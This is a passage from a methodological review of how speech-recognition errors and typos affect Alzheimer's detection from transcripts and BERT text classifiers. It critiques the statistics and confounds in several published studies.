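Repeating any of these tests at each deletion level would show whether the syntactic group loses usefulness faster than the lexical one. The simplest test is to train on each group alone. If F1 fell faster with only syntactic features than with only lexical ones, that would support Novikova and colleagues without the need to compare standard deviations.

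However, the methods can disagree sharply. Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features. The second group was almost a copy of the first, and the third was nearly unrelated to both. The target variable depended twice as strongly on what the first two groups shared as on the third. These are the importance scores.

| | Group 1 | Near-copy of group 1 | Unrelated group |
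|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the group | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Remove the group and retrain | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Train on the group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

Removing either of the two strongest groups made no difference, because the other replaced it. Lexical and syntactic features overlap less than those two groups do, but both contain counts that depend on text length, so removing one group could make it look less useful than it is. Shuffling features, like restoring them, can create impossible combinations.

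Scoring the features one at a time and then combining the scores is also risky. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) notes that summing the scores favours larger groups, while averaging them understates a group in which only a few features matter. The average z-scores in the regression have a related weakness. If a classifier relies on three of the 37 lexical features, the average shift of all 37 may be only weakly related to its loss of accuracy.

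### Experiments that come close

Fraser and colleagues recorded 24 patients and 16 healthy people telling the story of Cinderella. They measured 31 features of each transcript and 23 acoustic features, such as the length of pauses. Simulated transcription errors changed the transcript features but left the acoustic ones intact. The effect of the error rate on accuracy did not differ significantly between classifiers that used only transcript features and those that used both kinds (p = 0.21). With 40 speakers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also left out features that depend on sentence boundaries, so it cannot settle the question about syntax.

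Heitz, Schneider and Langer (2024), in *The Influence of Automatic Speech Recognition on Linguistic Features*, compared each feature's stability with its importance. They calculated 40 features from human transcripts of 156 picture descriptions and from the output of three speech recognisers. They trained a random forest on each version and used Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributed to its predictions. Important features were neither more nor less stable than unimportant ones. The least stable was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability score based on the length of words and sentences. It rose sharply because the recognisers produced longer sentences, but it remained fairly informative. Heitz and colleagues explain that such features often change in a similar way for all speakers, which preserves the differences between speakers. The importance scores don't measure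 how much each change reduced accuracy.

Real speech recognition errors would provide another test of the scale explanation. If syntactic features have larger coefficients only because they move less, then errors that move them more than lexical features should give lexical features the larger coefficients. Speech recognition may produce such errors. In *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease*, automatic and manual values correlated above 0.79 for measures of word classes and phrase patterns, which the paper treats as lexical, but only at 0.60 for sentence length. Nobody appears to have repeated the regression on such errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) examined how recognition errors in different types of words affect Alzheimer's detection, but left the effect of these errors on syntactic structure to future work.

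## Simulated speech recognition errors in Alzheimer's detection

A speech recogniser can drop, add or replace a word, and the word error rate (WER) counts all three errors equally. To test whether they are equally harmful, Balagopalan and colleagues introduced each kind of error separately into the DementiaBank transcripts and then tried to detect Alzheimer's disease. Deletions harmed detection most, as they did in a second collection and in an earlier draft of the study. The researchers' explanation is that deletions damage syntax more, but the evidence for this is weaker.

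### How they made the errors

The starting point was the method that Fraser and colleagues had used for progressive aphasia. A program picked words at random in the human transcripts until it had altered 20, 40 or 60% of them, and did one of three things:

- Deletion removed the word.
- Insertion added a word after it, namely the one most likely to come next according to a language model built from telephone conversations. If the speaker had actually said that word next, the program took the second most likely.
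- Substitution replaced the word with whichever of the model's 2,000 most common words sounded most like it, judged by how many speech sounds differed. "Sink", for example, might become "think".

If the model did not contain the chosen word, the program used a random word for the insertion or substitution.

Fraser and colleagues had mixed the three error types in each transcript and drawn the new words at random from likely candidates. Balagopalan and colleagues kept the types separate, which makes the comparison possible. But they always took the top candidate, so their errors are probably more regular than a real recogniser's.

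### The check against real speech recognition

Balagopalan and colleagues also transcribed the recordings with a real speech recogniser built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi. They compared its output with the simulated errors using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. The BLEU scores of the real and simulated transcripts correlated at 0.72 and 0.66.

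These correlations mean that transcripts that scored low in one version tended to score low in the other. They leave about half the variation unexplained, and they would be just as high if the real transcripts were all much worse than the simulated ones. BLEU also doesn't measure whether the same kinds of words were missing from both versions, or whether the errors changed clause length or vocabulary measures in the same way.

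Fraser and colleagues had made a more relevant check by comparing diagnostic accuracy on real and simulated errors. They ran their recordings through commercial dictation software, which got about 70% of the words wrong, and simulated errors at the same rate and in the same mix. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to 11 percentage points, so a sizeable difference is still possible.

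### The loss from each type of error

The classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers of ten units. It took about 500 features as input. At least 178 of these describe only the sound of the recording, such as pitch, so changing the transcript does not affect them. Balagopalan and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and kept all of a person's samples in the same fold, so that the network could not score well by recognising individuals.

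The table shows how a 40% error rate changes a 100-word description and how much F1 fell. The last column comes from a draft of the paper that circulated in 2019 and used a different neural network.

| Error type | Original words left | Total words | Loss of F1 | Loss of F1 in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 60 | 60 | more than 10% | more than 8% |
| Substitution | 60 | 100 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
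| Insertion | 100 | 140 | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Deletions were the most harmful errors in both the draft and the published paper. The estimate for substitutions is much less stable, since they were almost harmless in the draft but more than twice as harmful as insertions in the published paper. I would therefore be wary of any conclusion that depends on exactly how harmful substitutions are.

The middle columns suggest that insertions do so little harm because they leave everything the speaker said in place. Deletion and substitution remove the same number of original words, but deletion does more harm, so the number of words lost can't explain that difference. Possible explanations include the shorter text, the damaged sentences, or a similar-sounding substitute preserving part of the original word.

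The draft reports that using the real recogniser's transcripts lowered F1 from 79.99 to 73.97. It compares this drop to the effect of deleting about 48% of the words, but 48% is roughly the share of the recogniser's errors that were deletions. For example, a recogniser with a word error rate of 40% drops only 20% of the words if half its errors are deletions.

### Comparison with random noise

Any damage to the features might lower F1, so Balagopalan and colleagues also added random noise directly to the feature values:

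noisy value = original value + ε, where ε ~ N(0, (kσ)²)

Here σ is the feature's standard deviation over all samples, and k sets the amount of noise. With k = 0.4, a typical value moves by about 0.3 standard deviations, up or down.

In the draft, the fall in F1 differed significantly from the fall under random noise for deletions, but not for insertions (p = 0.84) or substitutions (p = 0.29). Balagopalan and colleagues concluded that insertions and substitutions affect classification much as random noise does, while deletions harm it more.

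The comparison depends on how one matches the two scales, since deleting 40% of words is not obviously equivalent to adding 0.4 standard deviations of noise. A different matching would move the noise curve closer to the deletion curve or further from it. Also, with so few error levels, a high p-value is weak evidence that two curves are alike.

### Which features track deletions

To explain the result, they looked for features that correlated more strongly with the amount of deletion than with the amount of insertion or substitution. Of the 18 they found in DementiaBank, 15 described syntax or discourse organisation. They argue that insertions and substitutions use probable words, which helps preserve sentence structure, while deletions leave gaps in it.

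This is plausible for insertions, where the program takes the preceding word into account. It is less convincing for substitutions, which the program chooses by sound and overall frequency, regardless of context. "The think is overflowing" is no more grammatical than "the is overflowing", although a parser may handle it better because a word still fills the noun's place.

The count of 15 out of 18 is also less striking because the feature set contains 202 syntactic and discourse features but only 98 lexical ones, so a random selection would come mostly from the first group. The next table compares the counts with those expected from random selection. It includes Healthy Aging, the second collection in the published paper, and Famous People, a set of interviews with 17 celebrities that the draft used in place of Healthy Aging.

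| Collection | Features that tracked deletions | Syntactic or discourse | Expected from group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DementiaBank | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Healthy Aging | 39 | 31 | 26 |
| Famous People | 45 | 33 | 30 |

All three counts are slightly above the expected number. In DementiaBank, random selection would produce a count of 15 or more about one time in ten even if the features were independent, which they are not.

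Deletions also hurt classification most in the other two collections. This part of the replication is more persuasive than the feature counts, particularly because the celebrities were speaking freely in interviews rather than describing a picture.

The boundary between lexical and syntactic features is also blurred. Most of the syntactic features in the draft's list are production rules, which record how often the parser builds a phrase in a particular way. The list includes both the share of phrases that consist of a pronoun such as "who" or "what", which is a production rule and counts as syntactic, and the share of words that are such pronouns, which counts as lexical. Particles, such as "over" in "running over", also appear once under each heading. Heitz and colleagues classify features based on parts of speech as syntactic, and under that convention every feature on the draft's list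 would describe syntax or discourse.

### Gradient-based importance

A feature can change closely with deletions but have little effect on the classifier's output, so Balagopalan and colleagues measured importance with gradients. The gradient of the network's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and all the others stay the same. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, the gradient of the score is the feature's weight, but in a neural network the gradient varies from text to text.

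For each feature, they added up the gradients over the healthy speakers' samples and subtracted the total for the patients' samples:

importance = Σ(healthy) ∂output/∂x − Σ(patients) ∂output/∂x

They rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the top ten features, apparently ten from each group. They did this separately for the healthy and Alzheimer's classes.

| Feature group | Healthy | Alzheimer's |
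|---|---|---|
| Syntax and discourse | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Lexical | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The gap is only 0.03, and the difference in group size alone could produce it. If every feature received a random score between 0 and 1, the ten highest of n scores would average 1 − 5.5/(n + 1), which is 0.97 for 202 features and 0.94 for 98. The larger group would lead by 0.03 even though neither group was more important.

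Another problem with the formula is that it measures how differently the network treats a feature in the two groups. If the network behaved like a simple weighted sum, each feature's gradient would be the same for every text, so the averages for patients and healthy speakers would cancel exactly, however large the feature's weight. The formula uses totals instead of averages, so a remainder would survive, but only because DementiaBank has more samples from healthy speakers than from patients. The score also comes from the clean transcripts, so it cannot show which features caused the errors once words were missing.

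The deletion result is fairly solid, and it is reasonable to hypothesize that deletions affect the classifier by changing syntactic features. Restoring those features, as the previous section described, would test this hypothesis.

### Why lexical features can still move further

Novikova and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, found that deletion shifted lexical features more than syntactic ones. This is compatible with the claim that syntax is most vulnerable to deletions, because the two studies measured different things.

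A feature's correlation with the error rate measures how consistently the feature changes, while its z-score measures how much it changes. If clauses per sentence fell from 1.21 to 1.20, 1.19 and 1.18 as more words were deleted, the rank correlation with the deletion rate would be a perfect −1, even though the total change was only 0.03. A feature that fell much further but rose slightly at one deletion rate would have a weaker correlation despite its larger overall change.

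Balagopalan and colleagues also kept only features that responded more to deletions than to the other errors. This tends to rule out features that depend mainly on text length, such as word count, which rises with insertions as reliably as it falls with deletions. Yet these features probably account for much of the lexical shift that Novikova and colleagues measured.

The features also differ, as the lexical group here consists mostly of averages and proportions, such as the share of nouns, whereas Novikova and colleagues used many raw counts. Their syntactic group came entirely from Lu's analyser. Balagopalan and colleagues also included Lu's measures, but none of these is on the draft's list of features that tracked deletions. The two results are therefore compatible, because Lu's broad averages may stay fairly stable while the frequencies of particular phrase types do not.

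Heitz and colleagues found a similar pattern with real recognition errors. Features based on parse trees often changed a lot, because a small error can alter the whole tree. Average word length and the moving-average type-token ratio, both lexical features, were among the most stable.

### The advice to penalise deletions

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend penalising deletions more heavily when training speech recognisers for dementia detection. They infer this from their simulations and did not build such a recogniser.

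Fraser and colleagues suggest that their dictation software left words out when its confidence in them was too low. A recogniser that avoids deletions has to output its best guess instead, which turns some deletions into substitutions and adds insertions where nobody spoke. If the published losses at 40% grow in proportion to the number of errors, one deletion does about as much harm as 1.6 substitutions or 3.6 insertions, so replacing deletions with substitutions one for one would help. But the simulated substitutions sound as much like the original word as the word list allows, and a recogniser's guess at a mumbled word could be much further off.

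A uniform penalty may also be too crude, because recognisers do not omit words at random. Heitz and colleagues suspect that some systems remove hesitations and repetitions, which may be symptoms. They also propose measures of transcript quality that penalise missing words more heavily. It is mildly encouraging that two groups reached similar advice, one from simulated errors and the other from real ones, though neither has tested it.

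Better evidence supports the more general point that the choice of recogniser matters. Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, transcribed 166 picture descriptions with two sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and trained simple classifiers on the words. With the larger version, a support vector machine's average of recall for patients and recall for healthy speakers rose from 73.5% to 78.5%. Switching from logistic regression to the support vector machine added only 0.9 points. Samanta did not separate the types of error, so it is unclear whether fewer deletions explain the improvement.

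### Equal errors in both classes

The simulations gave patients and healthy speakers the same error rate, but real recognisers usually make more errors on patients' speech. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, used two Whisper models to transcribe recorded voice commands from 83 older adults. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the WER was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for cognitively normal people. People with mild cognitive impairment did not differ from the normal group. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) reports tests of three recognisers on German recordings. All three had higher error rates for people with mild impairment than for healthy speakers, and the highest rates for people with dementia.

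The types of error can also differ between healthy speakers and patients. With Balagopalan and colleagues' own recogniser, deletions made up 53% of the errors on healthy speakers in DementiaBank and 43% of those on patients, while substitutions made up 43% and 51%. A penalty on deletions would therefore change the two groups' transcripts by different amounts, which could remove or create a difference that the classifier uses. Such differences may be one reason why automatic transcripts sometimes match or beat manual ones.

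The same amount of damage may affect the two classes differently. In *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text*, Novikova (2021) trained BERT on clean picture descriptions, then tested it on 48 transcripts with the words for the picture's people, places, objects and actions deleted. Accuracy fell only from 83% to 81%, and Novikova concluded that BERT was not sensitive enough to the loss of clinically important content.

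After the content was removed, the share of patients BERT identified rose from 79% to 96%, but the share of healthy people it labelled correctly fell from 88% to 67%. With 24 people in each class, that is four more patients detected and five more healthy people misdiagnosed. Removing the content apparently made descriptions look more like patients' descriptions, whether or not the speaker was a patient. A recogniser that drops content words could cause the same kind of false alarm in a classifier trained on human transcripts.

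## Real speech recognition errors in Alzheimer's detection

Because real speech recognisers usually make more errors on patients' speech, a classifier could learn to use that difference. Some researchers have reported that classifiers detect Alzheimer's disease better from automatic transcripts than from manual ones. There is fairly good evidence that classifiers can tolerate a word error rate of about 30%. The evidence that errors improve detection is much weaker, because most of it comes from the same 48 people.

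Those 48 people are the test set of ADReSS, a benchmark from a 2020 research competition. ADReSS contains 156 DementiaBank descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, half by people with Alzheimer's disease and half by healthy people matched for age and sex. The other 108 are for training.

### Accuracy with manual and automatic transcripts

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Useful Blunders*, used five speech recognisers from two families, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They ran each one as released and after further training on descriptions of the same picture by older adults in Wisconsin. They ran both versions with and without a language model that steers the output towards likely word sequences, which gave 20 sets of transcripts. They then fine-tuned and tested BERT on each set, using matched training. The highest accuracy was 86.7%, averaged over 100 rounds of fine-tuning, on a set with a WER of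 36.1%. An earlier paper had reported 82.6% for BERT on manual transcripts.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* instead trained its classifier on clean, manual transcripts. BERT turned each transcript into 768 numbers, the researchers compressed these to 108, and a support vector machine learned to separate the classes. The classifier labelled 42 of the 48 test speakers correctly from manual transcripts and also 42 from automatic transcripts with a WER of 33.9%, but it made different mistakes on the two types of transcript.

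| | Manual transcripts | Automatic transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients detected | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Healthy people misdiagnosed | 2 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Eight labels changed, seven of them from healthy to Alzheimer's. The classifier was trained without recognition errors, so it cannot have learned how such errors relate to a speaker's diagnosis. The errors made most of the affected descriptions look more like patients' descriptions, as deleting content words did in Novikova's experiment. With only eight changes, though, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time.

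Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, produced 36 sets of transcripts using 18 recognisers from four families, including Whisper, each as released and after fine-tuning on other DementiaBank recordings. The sets had WERs from 26.4% to 68.6%. The researchers trained three classifiers on each set: one used 35 linguistic features, one used BERT's representation of the text, and one combined the two. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs. The averages across the 36 sets were calculated from the published scores.

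| | Features | BERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual transcripts | 79.2 | 81.7 | 80.4 |
| Average of 36 automatic sets | 77.2 | 78.9 | 76.4 |
| Best automatic set | 85.4 | 84.6 | 82.5 |
| Automatic set with the lowest WER | 77.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Automatic sets that beat manual | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The paper emphasises that each classifier did better on some sets of automatic transcripts than on the manual transcripts. But this happened in only 21 of 108 comparisons, and results on the automatic sets were on average 2 to 4 points worse. All three classifiers did slightly worse on transcripts from the most accurate recogniser, a fine-tuned version of Whisper, than on the manual ones.

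### WER as a guide to detection accuracy

The most accurate recogniser did not give the best classifier in Li and colleagues' experiment either. Its WER was 28.5%, while the recogniser that gave the best classifier had a WER of 36.1%. Another recogniser, with a WER of 31.0%, gave worse results than the manual baseline. The least accurate recogniser had a WER of 55.9%, yet BERT's accuracy with it was only about two points below that baseline.

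Across Liu and colleagues' 36 sets, the BERT classifier still tends to be more accurate when WER is lower (the correlation is −0.62, calculated from the paper's tables). But the effect is small. A WER ten points lower goes with an accuracy about 1.6 points higher, which amounts to less than one of the 48 test speakers. WER is therefore useful for telling a good recogniser from a very bad one, but it is a poor way to choose between two good ones.

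Samanta attributed the better detection with the larger Whisper model to transcript quality, but never measured WER and used model size as a proxy for quality. The assumption is reasonable, since in Liu and colleagues' tests on similar recordings, the larger model had a WER of 49.9% and the smaller one 58.1%. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show that fewer errors caused the improvement. It also had no manual transcripts for comparison.

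Two recognisers with similar WERs can also leave out different parts of what was said. In their GPT-4 study, Heitz and colleagues measured a median WER of 35% for Whisper and 37% for Google's recogniser. With conventional linguistic features, the AUC was 0.874 for Whisper, 0.893 for Google and 0.885 for manual transcripts. These differences are well within the margin of error. They still recommend Google's recogniser, because they suspect that Whisper in particular removes repetitions.

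The effect of transcription errors may also depend on the type of classifier. In their earlier comparison of recognisers, Heitz and colleagues found that these errors harmed a BERT-based classifier more than one that used linguistic features.

### How errors can carry information about the diagnosis

A less accurate transcript can give a better diagnosis if its errors carry information about how the speaker sounded, most of which a manual transcript leaves out. A speech recogniser works from the sound, so its errors may depend on slurred pronunciation, a weak voice or long pauses. By contrast, a program that deletes words at random, without using the recording, can in principle only remove information about the speaker.

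Suppose a recogniser produces at least one garbled fragment in 60% of patients' transcripts and in 30% of healthy people's. If the classes are equally large, a classifier based only on whether a transcript contains a garbled fragment will be right 65% of the time. If the share is 45% in both classes, it will be right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The total number of garbled transcripts is the same in both cases, but they help the classifier only when their share differs between the classes.

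The table shows the size of the difference for picture descriptions. It gives medians for the English recordings, which Heitz and colleagues tested, and averages for the German recordings, which come from *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*.

| Recordings | Recogniser | Healthy | Mild impairment | Alzheimer's disease or dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSS (English) | Whisper | 31% | none | 43% |
| ADReSS (English) | Google | 30% | none | 40% |
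| PARLO (German) | Whisper | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| PARLO (German) | Parakeet | 7.8% | 10.4% | 17.1% |

The pattern depends partly on the task. When the German speakers had to name as many animals as possible in a minute, Whisper's WER was higher for people with mild impairment (21.6%) than for people with dementia (18.9%).

A classifier cannot use WER directly, because it has no correct transcript for comparison, but it can use the effects of errors on the text. To find these effects, Liu and colleagues examined which linguistic features their combined classifier gave more weight to with automatic transcripts. These included the number of words, average sentence length, and the shares of fillers (such as "uh") and repeated words. In the Alzheimer's group, the automatic transcripts had fewer words, shorter sentences, and higher shares of fillers and repetitions than the correct ones. Patients'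 descriptions already tend to be repetitive and hesitant, so the errors seem to exaggerate real symptoms.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The paper gives no figures for these changes and describes them only for the Alzheimer's group. If healthy people's transcripts became shorter and more repetitive by the same amount, the changes would not help the classifier tell the two groups apart. The finding also seems to conflict with Heitz and colleagues' suspicion that Whisper removes repetitions. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' best combined classifier used a version of Whisper fine-tuned on DementiaBank transcripts. The fine-tuning may have trained the model to keep hesitations and repetitions that the standard version drops.

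Li and colleagues used recognisers that build words letter by letter, so they can produce non-words such as "pookies" for "cookies". BERT often treated these non-words as signs of dementia, and treated correctly transcribed phrases about the picture as signs of health. For one patient with severe impairment, BERT put the probability of dementia at 0.505. Adding a language model made the same recogniser more accurate and its output more like ordinary English, but the probability fell to 0.026. This is only one case, and BERT had been fine-tuned separately for each version of the recogniser, so the change in the text may not be the only cause.

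### Which words the recogniser gets wrong

Errors could also be harmless because they mostly affect unimportant words. *Not All Errors Are Equal* tested this with a list of 39 keywords for people, objects and actions in the picture, such as "cookie", "sink" and "overflow". The WER for these keywords was 14.3%. They made up about a fifth of all words but only 9% of the errors, while function words accounted for 60% of the errors. Healthy speakers used keywords about twice as often as patients, and a recogniser that gets most keywords right preserves that difference.

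The researchers then removed words from the manual transcripts and measured how far each text moved towards the decision boundary. Removing function words moved the average text towards the Alzheimer's side, but even removing all of them did not move it across the boundary. Removing keywords did, but only after about 70% of them were gone, which is far above a keyword WER of 14.3%.

However, the error counts cover only the 40 speakers whose label stayed the same, not the eight whose label changed because of the errors. To show that keyword errors cause wrong labels, one would have to compare the keyword WER of the two groups. The recogniser had also been adapted to 59 hours of recordings from DementiaBank, so its training data contained these keywords many times. A general-purpose recogniser might miss more of them.

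The German recordings give a clearer example of how the same WER can affect test scores by different amounts. In one test, people named 15 pictured objects, and in another they named animals. Whisper's WER was almost identical in the two tests, at 17.6% and 17.7%. Scores calculated from its transcripts correlated with scores from manual transcripts at 0.92 for the objects and 0.99 for the animals.

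### Cues from the recording instead of the speaker

An error can be more common in patients' transcripts for reasons unrelated to their illness. When Li and colleagues' speech recognisers could not recognise any words, they produced single letters such as "i" and "a", or nothing. This output often shifted BERT's prediction towards dementia. The researchers listened to the recordings and found that most of these passages were nearly inaudible, with very quiet speech and a lot of noise.

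Quiet speech may be a real symptom. Cohn and colleagues found that people with dementia spoke more quietly than cognitively normal people when reading voice commands, and that loudness helped to predict recognition errors. But a patient may also have sat further from the microphone, or the way the benchmark was prepared may be a cause. Heitz and colleagues found that the noise removal applied to the ADReSS recordings also removed substantial amounts of speech, leaving several files with little or no intelligible voice, so they went back to the original recordings.

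*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), a classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy on the Pitt corpus using only the silent parts of the recordings. ADReSS comes from this corpus, which is part of DementiaBank. If the silent parts are enough to predict the diagnosis, background noise or recording equipment must differ between the groups. A recogniser that makes more errors on one type of background noise could pass that difference on to a classifier that uses only text.

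Interviewers' speech is another possible source of misleading cues. In Samanta's classifier, the words and word pairs that most strongly indicated Alzheimer's disease included "okay", "going picture" and "tell going". The word pairs could come from a prompt such as "tell me what is going on in the picture", which becomes "tell going picture" after the program removes common function words. Samanta interprets such terms as vague language and hesitation, and does not describe removing the interviewers' speech. If interviewers had to prompt patients more often, the classifier may partly have detected the prompts, and the larger Whisper model may have done better partly because it transcribed them more accurately.

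### How much a small test set can show

The ADReSS test set has 48 speakers, so each one accounts for 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. Li and colleagues' improvement from 82.6% to 86.7% therefore amounts to two more speakers classified correctly. The paper's confidence intervals come from 100 rounds of fine-tuning, but every round used the same test speakers, so the intervals reflect only randomness in training. For a classifier that labels 42 of 48 people correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar speakers runs from about 75% to 94%.

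Testing both kinds of transcript on the same people makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough. If the two classifiers disagree on eight people, as in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a net gain of two means that the classifier using automatic transcripts was right about five of them and the one using manual transcripts was right about three. Eight tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 73% of the time.

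The manual baseline is also uncertain. On these same 48 people, BERT-based classifiers using manual transcripts scored 81.7% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, 82.6% in the paper that Li and colleagues used for comparison, and 87.5% in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. The choice of classifier thus mattered more than the supposed benefit of recognition errors. The highest of these scores is slightly above Li and colleagues' best score with automatic transcripts.

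Choosing the best of many results adds a further bias. Liu and colleagues' 36 BERT scores have a mean of 78.9% and a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The best of 36 random draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, which here would be 84.8%. The actual best score was 84.6%, so the best-scoring recogniser does not stand out from the others. Some recognisers are probably better than others for this task, but the researchers would need to test them on new speakers to find out which.

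Samanta avoided the small test set by running five-fold cross-validation five times on 166 people. A t-test on the 25 results gave p = 0.0007 for the difference between the two Whisper models with the support vector machine. But the 25 results are not independent, because each person appears in the test data five times and any two training sets within a repetition share three quarters of their people.

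A common correction for this overlap multiplies the variance of the differences by 1/25 + 1/4, instead of the 1/25 used in the ordinary t-test, where 1/4 is the ratio of test to training speakers. This lowers t from 3.88 to 1.44 and raises p to about 0.16. The larger model may still be better, but the experiment does not establish that it is.

### A comparison that favoured manual correction

Soroski, da Cunha Vasco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data*, found the opposite of Li and colleagues' result in a different group of people. They recorded 72 patients from a Canadian memory clinic and 77 healthy people, transcribed the recordings with Google's speech recogniser, and had people correct the transcripts. They then trained four kinds of classifier on the uncorrected and corrected transcripts separately.

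Correction raised the AUC of all four classifiers by 0.063 to 0.072 for descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture. BERT's AUC rose from 0.618 to 0.686. When participants talked about a pleasant experience, the gains ranged from 0.020 to 0.133.

Class-dependent errors offer one explanation. In the picture descriptions, the WER was 38% for patients and 34% for healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the errors may have removed useful words without adding much information about who was ill. The gap between patients and healthy people was much wider in the ADReSS recordings.

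The people who corrected the transcripts also added punctuation, which Google's recogniser had almost entirely left out. Many of the features describe grammar and depend on sentence boundaries, so some of the improvement may have come from the added full stops. The reported p-values also come from repeated cross-validation and are probably too low, as in Samanta's experiment. Even so, manual correction helped in all eight comparisons, a more consistent result than any of the evidence that errors improve detection.

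### When the recogniser, microphone or accent changes

A classifier that has learned one recogniser's errors may fail with a different recogniser. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report training on one recogniser's transcripts and testing on another's. When Cohn and colleagues switched to a larger Whisper model, the gap in WER between people with dementia and cognitively normal people shrank. If a classifier relies on garbled words to detect dementia, a similar update could make it miss patients. A poor microphone could have the opposite effect and make it label healthy people as having dementia.

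*CCMAN* (2026) tries to prevent this by training on transcripts from three different recognisers for every recording. Its data come from 843 people over 50, including 100 with dementia and 245 with mild impairment. A classifier trained this way is less likely to depend on the quirks of one system, but it also loses any advantage those quirks might have provided.

Accents and second languages create a further risk. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, studied 1,395 people in the UK. They tested classifiers only on healthy people, so every diagnosis of impairment was a false alarm. The best classifiers, which were language models fine-tuned on automatic transcripts, wrongly labelled 13.2% of people who spoke only English as impaired, but 33.2% of people who also spoke Somali, Chinese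 or a South Asian language.

WER did not differ significantly between the language groups, so recognition errors are not an obvious explanation. Classifiers that used text showed a significant difference between the groups, while those that used only the sound of the voice did not. Multilingual speakers' choice of words may therefore be the cause. But the WER comparison is weak, especially for the South Asian speakers, since only 14 of the 101 had a manual transcript. Whisper's WER for Somali speakers was 60%, against 39% for healthy people who spoke only English.

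Pahar and colleagues also trained classifiers on DementiaBank and tested them on healthy people's descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture. The classifiers correctly labelled 70% of the people who spoke only English and 58% of the multilingual speakers.

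## Spelling errors and fine-tuned BERT classifiers

Speech recognisers mostly output real words, so the BERT classifiers in the previous section usually received words that were in their vocabulary. A typo often produces a string that is not a word. Naive Bayes ignores such strings, but BERT splits them into pieces that may have nothing to do with the intended word. In experiments from 2020 and 2021, typos reduced the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT models far more than they had reduced that of the word-count classifiers on Reuters news. Differences in texts and tasks explain part of the gap, and the way BERT splits words probably explains much of the rest.

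### How BERT splits a misspelt word

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,522 pieces. Most common words are single pieces, and BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, splits rarer words into several. It takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of a word, then does the same with what is left until it reaches the end.

*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) uses the example of "nature", which BERT's tokeniser keeps as one piece when it is spelt correctly. The tokeniser has no piece for the misspelling "natuee", so it takes the longest beginning it can match, "nat", and splits the remaining "uee" into "ue" and "e". Because "nature" has its own piece, BERT learned these three from other words.

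The same sentence contains three more typos. "Rathee" becomes "rat" and "hee", "8ts" becomes "8" and "ts", and "abd" stays whole because it is in the vocabulary. The four typos lengthen the sentence from 13 pieces to 17. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that film-review sentences grew by 29.8% on average when their typo generator was set to 40%. BERT accepts at most 512 pieces, so a long text with many typos may lose its ending.

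When a misspelling splits a word into new pieces, BERT represents the word very differently. Researchers usually measure the difference with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. In *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022), the closest one-word synonyms averaged 0.76 in BERT's last layer, but the pairs with the lowest similarity included misspellings such as "completly". According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey, Benamar and colleagues tested two French versions of BERT on real misspellings. The average similarity between the wrong and right forms was 0.39 in medical texts, 0.27 in emails and 0.19 in legal texts.

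A typo also affects the words around it. In each layer, BERT recalculates the vector of every piece using information from all the pieces in the text, so "nat" affects the representation of "human". The extra pieces also shift the position of every word that follows. But "human" also affects the representation of "natuee", and may help BERT recover some of its meaning.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared typos with missing words across five tokenisers. One wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The paper emphasises a larger ratio, between 4 and 10, but this comes from corrupting equal percentages of characters and words, and 10% of characters is many more edits than 10% of words. The number of changed tokens also doesn't fully measure the damage, because word errors moved a sentence's representation about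 three times as far as character errors that changed the same number of tokens.

### BERT on film reviews with typos

Kumar and colleagues were building a system to screen job applicants over WhatsApp, and the applicants' messages contained many typos. They tested BERT on three standard datasets rather than on the applicants' messages: long IMDB film reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), and pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings (STS-B). A program picked a percentage of the characters in each text at random and replaced each with a character from a neighbouring key. The researchers added these typos before splitting the data into training and test sets, so both sets contained the same kind of errors (matched training).

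The table gives F1 for the two sentiment tasks and the correlation with human ratings for sentence pairs. The second column is an estimate that assumes the errors are spread evenly.

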